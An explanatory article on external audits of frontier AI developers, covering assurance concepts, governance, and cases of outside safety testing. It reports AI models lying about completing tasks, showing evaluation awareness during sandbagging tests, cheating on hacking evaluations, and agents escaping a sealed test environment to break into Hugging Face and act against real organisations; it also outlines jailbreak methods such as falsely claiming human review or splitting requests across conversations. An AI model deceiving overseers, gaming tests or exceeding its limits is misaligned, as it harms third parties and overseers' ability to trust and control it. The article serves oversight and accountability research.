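# External audits of AI companies and their relation to law and regulation

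## What an audit is

In an external audit of an AI company, a qualified outsider checks the company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, so that people who cannot look inside the company have some reason to rely on the result. The idea comes mostly from accounting, where an audit firm examines a company's ledgers for its shareholders and signs an opinion on the accounts. Proponents of AI audits want similar checks on, for example, whether a developer ran the safety tests it describes, or whether its security would stop a thief from copying its models.

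Most current proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks, because they think capability tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending does. Statutes tend to use training compute and revenue instead, presumably because those are easier to prove. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only build products on another company's model, unless they add significantly to what the model can do.

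Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in 2024. These documents are useful to an auditor because they contain promises, and an outsider with the right records can check whether the company kept them.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants use the term "assurance engagement" for a job in which a professional gives an opinion for others to rely on. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), used by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (MIA), lists five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. The three parties are the auditor, the auditee (the company being examined) and the users of the report.

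Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. Before selling the developer a policy, an insurer wants to know whether the developer keeps this promise. The developer is the auditee and the insurer is a user of the report. The subject matter is the developer's testing and release decisions over, say, the past year. The criteria come from the framework and perhaps an industry standard. The auditor gathers evidence by collecting test logs and approval emails, interviewing staff and maybe rerunning some of the tests. The conclusion is a written opinion on whether the developer kept to its framework, including the auditor's reasons and level of confidence.

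According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, an engagement meets the international framework only if someone other than the responsible party will use the report. The user can be in the same company as the responsible party, as when a board commissions an opinion on what its managers are doing.

Criteria are harder to set. ICAEW wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The company develops AI responsibly" fails this test, because two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree. If auditors check a company only against its own claims, the company also has an incentive to claim very little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only statement is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that without anyone learning anything useful. They therefore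 want auditors to apply outside standards too, including informal best practice, although it is hard for informal practice to meet ICAEW's requirements.

Auditors can also do more or less work before they sign. For company accounts, accountants use "audit" only for engagements that give "reasonable" assurance, and call lighter engagements that give "limited" assurance reviews. People who write about AI often use "audit" for both. Brundage and colleagues' four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels is partly an attempt to restore the distinction.

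### How an audit differs from other checks

The field has no settled vocabulary. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or a company, verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination that can include both.

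If a laboratory puts 300 virology questions to a developer's model and reports that it got 60% right, that is a model evaluation. The score doesn't show whether customers use the same model, or whether anyone at the company acted on the result. It also may not mean much, because evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to construct, as the Center for Democracy and Technology notes.

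In red-teaming, experts attack the system. Five biologists might spend two weeks trying to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and then list the tricks that worked. If they find none, the company has learned only that five people failed in two weeks. An auditor can use evaluations and red-team reports as evidence, but neither contains a judgement on whether the company met its criteria.

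Government inspectors act on the authority of the state. Food regulators, for instance, take random samples of milk along the supply chain. A private auditor usually gets access by contract and cannot impose fines. The distinction between inspections and audits is blurry, though. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across industries, classifies public inspections of nursing homes as third-party audits. A law can also require a company to hire an auditor, as the Illinois audit requirement for AI developers does.

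Certification gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a farm meets the US federal organic standard and can carry the label. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end in a mixed opinion and a list of faults. According to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), certification also needs predefined standards and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

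Internal auditors do much the same work as external ones. They might check the records of their company's last six releases to see whether anyone skipped the biological weapons test. But they work for the company and report to its board, so an insurer reading their findings would still have to trust the company.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's properties and risks. If the card for the imaginary model reports a pass on the biological weapons test, that is the auditee's claim, and an auditor would check whether it is true. Cards often include findings from outside testers, which helps somewhat. But Brundage and colleagues point out that when those testers rely on non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

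A company may also pick and pay a consultant to audit it. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call this a third-party audit, while others would deny that it is external oversight at all because the company pays for it. They advise looking at the actual arrangements rather than the label, which seems right.

### Where the external auditor comes in

In risk management, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses how likely and how bad it would be, acts to treat the risk, and monitors whether that was enough. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives examples for an AI company. Staff can search databases of past incidents to identify risks, and run penetration tests to assess weaknesses. They can treat a misuse risk by training the model further on carefully chosen data, or by letting customers use the model only through an interface that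 the company controls.

Companies in many industries divide up this work according to the Three Lines Model of the IIA, the Institute of Internal Auditors. Applied to the imaginary developer, with the external auditor added at the end, it looks like this:

| Who | Job | In the biological weapons example | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating teams (first line) | Build the product and manage its risks | Run the test, add safeguards | Senior management and the board |
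| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | Advise, monitor and challenge the operating teams | Ask whether the test was hard enough | Senior management, sometimes also the board |
| Internal audit (third line) | Check independently that risk management works | Sample past releases for skipped tests | The board |
| External auditor | Give an opinion for others to rely on | Check the records and the work of all the above | The users of the report |

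The external auditor comes last because it relies on the work of the others, though the IIA stresses that its three lines all operate at once. No outsider could repeat every test a developer runs, so much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer's own staff catch the problems they are responsible for catching. In the IIA's scheme, external auditors stand outside the three lines and provide additional assurance, either to satisfy laws and regulators or at the request of managers or the board. Schuett also describes a rival scheme for banks that counts external auditors and government supervisors as a fourth line.

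The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. It was called the Three Lines of Defense until 2020, when the institute dropped "of Defense" because internal auditors also advise and look ahead, according to the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a July 2026 revision, which keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

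The evidence for the model is remarkably thin given how popular it is. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit taken alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of units that had undergone an audit perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But the sample was small, and the perceived decline may not have been real. Schuett also collects serious criticisms of the model. Operating teams have often had reason to put profit ahead of safety, risk staff may see only what those teams choose to show them, and when several people share responsibility, it can happen that nobody takes it. An external auditor might help with the first two problems. It is less clear that one would help with the third, since an auditor gives everybody else one more person to rely on.

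In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the three lines, although the big technology companies did seem to have internal audit functions. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for one but warned that it adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still treats the function largely as something for developers to set up. If nobody inside a company has been checking its controls, an external auditor has less to build on and must either do more work or offer a weaker conclusion.

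### How the idea developed

Mökander and colleagues trace the field of AI auditing to a 2014 article by Sandvig and co-authors, *Auditing Algorithms*. Much of the early work looked for discrimination, and much of it was done by people with no special access. The best-known case is probably Gender Shades, which found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned ones. The vendors quickly improved their systems after the results were published. Raji and colleagues add that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition but for years failed to measure demographic differences, so it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people.

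Many of these studies were not audits by the accountants' definition, because nobody had engaged the researchers and they often had no agreed standard to apply. Raji and colleagues conceded this in 2022, but objected that lawmakers were mostly proposing to have companies audit themselves, even though outsiders had found many of the worst harms. To see what makes outside scrutiny work, they compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They grouped the differences under five headings: how the target and scope are chosen, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what must happen after the report. They concluded that audits that neglected these features were unlikely to produce real accountability.

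An auditor can test a hiring tool for the one job it does, but a large language model can end up in a medical product or a spell-checker, and its developer may not know which. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed addressing this problem by auditing large language models at three layers.

- Governance audits examine the company that builds the model: its procedures, its division of responsibilities and its records of how it developed the model. They need the widest access.
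- Model audits examine the model itself after its initial training and before release, for properties such as robustness, truthfulness and how easily an attacker could extract its training data.
- Application audits examine a product built on the model, asking whether its purpose is legal and what it does to its users over time. Seeing the product's inputs and outputs is often enough.

Each layer of auditing informs the others. Model auditors document a model's limitations, and application auditors check that the product respects them. The developer receives logs of what went wrong in use, and the next governance audit checks whether it has any process for acting on them. Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be mandatory for every provider of large language models, but left open who should carry them out. The scheme's benchmarks and list of risks are now more dated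 than its division into layers. The benchmarks come from the time of GPT-3, and the list covers stereotypes, privacy leaks and misinformation, but includes little on the catastrophic misuse that now dominates safety frameworks.

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the upper two layers and largely leave applications to others, arguing that an audit of a downstream product is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model underneath. They cover the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. They also widen the risks to include deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work at organisations that test AI models or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions,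 which could expect more work if the proposal succeeded.

The paper came out with the public launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage had co-founded the year before. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor provides a majority of the money, and that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered free credits for using their models. AVERI plans some pilot audits, aiming to go,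 in Brundage's words, "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", but it does not intend to become an audit firm. Brundage told Kahn that existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, could take on that work.

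## Why outside audits might reduce risk

If audits make AI safer, they do so by changing what people do as they prepare for the audit or after they read the report, since the report itself doesn't change the model.

### Four ways an audit could lower risk

An auditor might find a fault that the company missed. Full audits of frontier developers are still rare, so the best evidence of this comes from outside testers.

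In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began searching OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers broke a prototype safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. This continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed the faults in its product configuration that had let malicious content get in or out without triggering moderation.

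The work ran across two launches, so it is hard to tell which repairs came before release. The timing is clearer for another group of testers, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds and that the company deployed fixes before launch.

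Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifiers, the filters that scan conversations for jailbreaks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Another attack disguised harmful requests so well that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of fixing that one vulnerability. The testers found some of the faults before deployment and some after, but Anthropic doesn't say when each was found.

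The case closest to an audit came before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model for anyone to download. OpenAI retrained the model itself to estimate how dangerous it could become if someone else retrained it to do harm. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. It changed the final retraining process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

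The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves and chose what to include. Their own staff might have found some of the faults a month later. But the details are specific enough that the outsiders probably caught things the companies had missed.

The second way audits might reduce risk is by leading companies to prepare for them. Staff who know that someone will ask for the test logs are more likely to run the tests and keep the logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. This is plausible but very hard to measure, because faults that a company prevents don't appear in any report.

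Audits could also force repairs that a company would rather put off. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over the agent's computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day without being forced to, though CAISI's testing included the released product, so the fix may have come too late for some users. Accepting a finding that a model needs six more months of work would cost a company far more. None of the cases above involved such a finding, so they are weak evidence of whether an audit could delay a release against the company's wishes.

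An auditor who works with several developers can pass lessons from one to another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, then published one covering the whole group. Comparisons like this can show a lagging developer what is possible. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. However, confidentiality limits how much an auditor can share. The auditor can probably warn a second company about a type of attack, but not explain how the first company stops it.

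### Why outsiders can't judge for themselves

The full argument for audits has six premises. An auditor can't satisfy all of them alone.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Developers know more about their risks than outsiders do | The state of the industry |
| Commercial pressure biases developers' judgements of themselves | The state of the industry |
| Publishing more information would not close the gap | Partly the technology, partly what developers choose to publish |
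| An auditor can find the truth | The auditor's skill, and access granted by the developer or required by law |
| The auditor will report it | The auditor's honesty, and a contract or law that allows publication |
| Someone will act on the report | The board, customers, insurers or a regulator |

Customers can't see a developer's unreleased models or find out how closely it monitors them. But developers don't know everything about their models either. The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and the developers had presumably looked for them first. An auditor therefore has to learn what the company knows and also look for problems it has missed.

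AI companies face commercial pressure to release models before their competitors do, and their own employees decide whether a model is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a deadline. They also worry about groupthink, where members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a finding by the testing organisation Apollo Research that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. But a reader of the card cannot tell what OpenAI left out.

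Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more but keep some facts secret. A detailed account of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon would help that person, as would a full description of the safeguards. AISI's testers worked with OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and could read the reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI says this let them find faults that an ordinary attacker would have had much more trouble finding, which is a good reason to share such material with testers but not publish it.

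An insurer may need an expert to interpret even public information about a model before deciding what to charge. For example, the same GPT-5.5 system card covers tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of biological knowledge, but it consistently declined to give detailed practical help with high-risk requests. SecureBio did not systematically check whether jailbreaks could get around those refusals, and it tested versions that differed slightly from the released one.

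### Whether an auditor can find the truth

The usual objection to the claim that outside audits reduce risk is that they can give false reassurance. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an AI coding tool in which no attack succeeded. A researcher later broke the same tool in 60–80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the researcher used an attack designed for that tool. But a customer who dropped other precautions after seeing the first result would have been better off without the test.

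Proponents reply that auditors should state exactly what they checked and how confident they are. This helps careful readers but may not help many others. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap," in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less.

Nobody yet knows how to test for some risks, so auditors can't check for them, and some existing tests are becoming less reliable. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and found none. But in one of the tests, 52% of the samples in which the model had an incentive to do badly contained reasoning that showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment evaluation. OpenAI concedes that this complicates the interpretation. The model may behave well in general, or only when it detects a test.

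Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research lab Transluce found that models respond slightly differently depending on who they are told the user is. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities.

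One reply is that an auditor doesn't need a test for every risk, because it can check whether the company searches for new risks, records near misses and has a working procedure for withdrawing a model. But this kind of audit is easier to criticize as box-ticking.

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic statement of the charge that audits may reassure people without achieving anything else. From the 1980s, auditing in Britain spread well beyond company accounts to organisations such as hospitals and universities. Power argued that auditors could seldom observe the quality of medical care or teaching directly, so they checked the organisation's systems for controlling quality. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Sometimes the real work carried on as before, separate from the paperwork,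 and sometimes it got worse because staff aimed at whatever the auditors measured.

An AI developer could hold a safety meeting with minutes before every release at which nobody ever objects. An auditor could confirm that all the meetings took place without assessing whether they reduced risk.

Brundage and colleagues share the worry. They want auditors to choose their own tests and borrow from penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for whatever weakness they can find. Power's critique seems to apply much less to this kind of work than to reviews of a company's procedures, since a jailbreak either works or it doesn't. But for risks that have no test, those reviews are the main thing an auditor can offer.

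Auditing also takes money and time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few people have this expertise, and some of them might do more good working on safety inside a company. A slow audit could delay a useful model, or describe one that customers have already stopped using. Testing can also cause harm. During a routine AI Security Institute test that began in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the test, according to OpenAI. The institute says that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

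Delay is probably the easier problem to solve. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards while the company was still developing them, and METR designed its review to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that one shared audit can save many customers the cost of doing their own checks. They also think auditing should improve faster if one expects AI to progress faster, because faster progress brings larger risks. Someone who expects slow progress could reasonably decide that deeper audits aren't worth the money yet.

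### Whether the auditor will report it, and whether anyone will act

An auditor may not be free to publish what it finds. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result. The companies in METR's review also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient with a company that might hire it again. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

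An auditor can report a serious fault but can't make anyone fix it. But in response to the report, a board could delay the release, customers could buy from someone else, an insurer could raise its premium, and a regulator could impose a penalty if the law provides for one.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that would give users help with cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and its own outside testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. AISI could not check this because of what The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes as a configuration issue. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such testing is of limited use if the testers can't verify the fix and the company has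 no obligation to listen. OpenAI did listen in this case, and the fix may well have worked, but nobody outside the company could make it delay the release for a second test.

Voluntary audits can also put the companies that agree to them at a disadvantage. An audited developer pays for the audit and may have to publicise its faults, while a rival can make the same safety claims without an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they hope that audited companies will win government contracts and get better insurance terms, and that competitors will then want audits too. That might work for customers such as banks and hospitals, but it seems less likely to work for people who mostly want the cheapest or most capable model. A legal requirement would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but it wouldn't apply to developers outside its jurisdiction.

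Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI can still test a model after its release, but that is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

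## What auditors would examine

Most outside assessors of frontier AI developers have concentrated on the models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that outsiders seldom assessed a company's safeguards or safety culture. Their proposal for auditing whole companies also covers computing hardware and governance.

### The objects of an audit

The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that comes out of training. An auditor wants to know what the model can do and what it tends to do. The useful records are the company's test results and their raw logs, the training logs, and samples of the training data. The auditor would run private tests that the company has never seen and repeat some of the company's tests. It would also examine a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to see how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed.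 In interviews, it would ask the staff who ran the tests which results they left out.

Repeating a company's tests is worthwhile because the results can differ. In comments on a draft report about California's AI policy, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) points out that the research group Epoch AI ran a mathematics benchmark on OpenAI's o3-mini model and got substantially different results from OpenAI's own. Small differences in set-up can change a score a lot, so the discrepancy doesn't imply that either side cheated.

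Customers usually use the model through a deployed system, which adds standing instructions, filters that scan questions and answers, tools such as web search, and monitoring for abuse. To examine this system, the auditor needs the history of its settings, including every change to the filters, and the reports of past incidents. The auditor can measure how much each safeguard contributes by attacking the system with that safeguard on and then off. It should also compare statistical patterns in the audited model's answers with those in the answers customers receive, because a company could accidentally or deliberately submit one version and sell another. It should interview the engineers who can loosen a filter and whoever must approve the change.

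Auditors would examine computing hardware because thieves could copy model weights from it and the company could use it for undisclosed training runs. To check security, they would read access logs, list everyone who can copy the weights, hire hackers to attempt a break-in, and ask the security team about the attempts it has seen. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

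To look for hidden training runs, the auditor would compare the computing power the company has with the work it can account for. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and can explain what 80,000 of them did last quarter. The other 20,000 may have been idle, the company may keep poor records, or it may be hiding a training run. This accounting is technically hard, and in a light audit the auditor would probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

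Developers also use some models only inside the company, often with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than the public versions. An auditor would want a list of these models, a record of the systems and data each one may access, logs of what they did, and any incident reports. The auditor could run the usual tests for dangerous capabilities and check whether the company's monitoring detects when an AI agent does something forbidden. The researchers who use these models every day are probably the best people to interview.

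An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why internal records matter. OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material for cheating on the test. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, note that OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. An auditor reading the internal logs in June might have asked what happened next. The later independent investigation did not cover governance, although it described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach.

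Governance covers who decides on a release, what the board sees, and how staff raise concerns. The records include release checklists, decision memos, meeting notes, board papers and logs of problems that staff reported to managers. An auditor can test governance by tracing a few past releases to check whether the safety tests finished before the sign-off and whether the warnings in the testers' report appeared in the summary that the board read. It can also follow some staff complaints from filing to answer. In interviews, it could ask people in the safety, security, policy and product teams separately who has the power to stop a release, which may reveal disagreement that the documents would not show.

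Interviews about governance are weak evidence because staff can rehearse their answers, but governance affects how far an auditor should trust the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves a closer reading if its author's bonus depended on the launch date. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds in its California comments that outsiders can't judge a developer's safeguards without knowing how it measures whether they work, how it decides that the remaining risk is low enough, and how it plans to respond if something goes wrong.

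### Why one component is not enough

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms.

One problem, called portfolio blindness, occurs when an auditor checks the flagship chatbot and finds it well controlled, while the company supplies a large customer with a special version that has fewer guardrails. Another is configuration drift, in which the system changes after the audit. The company connects a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users to a different model, and the audit's conclusion no longer applies. The Center for Democracy and Technology raises a similar problem with system cards. Each update may be too small to need a new card, but a series of updates can change a model considerably.

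Parts of an AI system that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan a burglary in one conversation but answer each step separately in five others, or carry out the plan when it works as an agent with access to tools. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A company may also defend its public product well but leave the computers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

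These examples are convincing, but "the company as a whole" is hard to audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine findings about models, hardware and governance into one assessment of a company's risk. They accept audits of single components, as long as the auditor states the assumptions under which the component represents the rest of the company.

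There is also a case for narrower audits. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, would tailor outside assessment to circumstances such as how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, how customers will use it, and whether the company has its own experts. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) points out that measuring one specific harm against a defined standard can be very effective at prompting action, such as a compulsory repair or keeping a product off the market. A company may find it easier to ignore a broad audit with many findings.

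### A worked example

A hypothetical developer publishes this claim: "Our safeguards prevent our model from giving meaningful help to anyone making a biological weapon." The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. A filter scans every conversation and cuts off dangerous ones, and a team reviews the accounts that trigger it. Biologists at approved laboratories can apply for an exemption from the filter.

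The auditor first asks for the company's internal definition of "meaningful help", because the term is too vague to check. The company counts help as meaningful if it would let someone with a biology degree complete a step that they couldn't complete with textbooks and a search engine. Outside biologists review this definition and find it reasonable. The auditor then breaks the claim into seven sub-claims.

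| Sub-claim | Evidence | What a test of the model alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified the right dangers | Its written analysis of who might attack and how, reviewed by outside biologists | Routes to a weapon that nobody wrote test questions about |
| It knows what the model could do without safeguards | Tests on a version that doesn't refuse; raw logs of the company's own tests | Not much, if the testers try hard enough |
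| The safeguards stop determined attackers | Attacks by biologists and jailbreak experts, with each safeguard on and off | Whether the filter catches what the model lets through |
| The safeguards cover every route to the model | A list of all versions and customers; the same forbidden requests sent by each route | Exempt customers, older versions, internal tools |
| Staff act on alarms | A sample of past alarms; a suspicious test account; interviews with reviewers | Alarms that nobody reads |
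| Nobody can steal the weights | Access logs; an attempted break-in; interviews with security staff | Theft, after which the filter and the reviewers are irrelevant |
| The company keeps the safeguards when they are inconvenient | The history of changes; release decisions; interviews with product managers | Safeguards that someone weakened after the test |

The published claim is true only if all seven sub-claims are true. If the sub-claims were independent and the auditor were 90% sure of each, it would be about 48% sure of the published claim (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). An attacker can also choose the weakest route.

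The audit takes six weeks. The auditor asks the model 400 dangerous questions, and it refuses them all. A model test would end there with a perfect score. In the second week, one of the hired biologists gets past the refusals and the filter by splitting a laboratory procedure into harmless-looking questions across several conversations. The company repairs the filter, and the attack stops working.

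The change history shows that in March an engineer made the filter less sensitive because biology students had complained that it kept interrupting their homework. Nobody repeated the safety tests. Forty laboratories have exemptions, and at three of them people who have left can still log in. Staff look at most alarms within two hours on weekdays, but an alarm that the auditor sets off on a Friday night waits until Monday. The auditor's attempts to break in fail, but the auditor has time to try only two of the company's five data centres.

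The auditor can't endorse the company's original statement. It could say that between 1 May and 12 June, after repairs, the safeguards on the public product stopped every attack the auditor tried. It would add that the company managed its laboratory exemptions, weekend monitoring and filter changes badly, and that the auditor formed no view on three data centres. An insurer could use these findings, perhaps by refusing to insure the company until someone reads the alarms at weekends.

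Some doubt would remain even if the company fixed all of this, because nobody can run the decisive experiment of giving the model to people who are trying to build a weapon and seeing how far they get. The auditor has to rely on biologists' judgement about which steps are hard, and the biologists may be wrong.

### Four categories of risk

Biological weapons are one item in one of the four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover.

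- Intentional misuse means that someone uses the system to do harm. Besides weapons, this includes cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and sexual images of children or of adults who never consented.
- Unintended system behaviour means that the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. The category also includes loss of control, in which people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or the system resists them. Some other taxonomies list that separately.
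- Information security covers the theft of weights, research or customers' data, and sabotage of the models.
- Emergent social phenomena are harms that grow out of how people and AI systems interact. Examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that a chatbot brings on or makes worse, and self-harm that it makes easier.

The social category would probably be the hardest to audit. Dependence can build up over months of conversation, so test questions are unlikely to reveal it. The auditor would need complaints, records of how people use the product over time, and any findings from the company's own researchers.

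Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and those that did no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This check is weaker than it sounds because they could set aside incidents they considered minor, and because a catalogue of past incidents can't include a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

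They also leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI or the economic effects of automation. No single company's action directly causes these harms, so it is hard to see what an auditor would hold the company to.

Existing rules cover the four categories unevenly. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social effects. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, state laws on frontier developers, fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover social effects.

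### Catastrophic and everyday harms

That gap is part of a wider dispute about which harms auditors should examine. Lawmakers who regulate frontier developers have mostly focused on catastrophes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state rules with international ones and finds that they converge on requiring a safety framework for a set of severe harms. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines a "critical safety incident" as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. This definition would presumably exclude harms such as the defrauding of a pensioner or the unfair rejection of a job applicant.

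One reason for auditors to focus on catastrophic risks is that the market is unlikely to deal with them by itself. Kolt (2024, *Washington University Law Review*) argues that AI developers have little incentive to install adequate safeguards because they don't bear the cost of harms that fall on society at large. He adds that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how harmful it is to overlook rare disasters.

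*‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI agents under test carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites during 2026. None of these was a catastrophe, but they involved real systems outside the test. They make the usual reply that AI disasters are speculative less convincing. An earlier analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly, for example, contrasted the "concrete, common" risks of automated decisions with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly existential.

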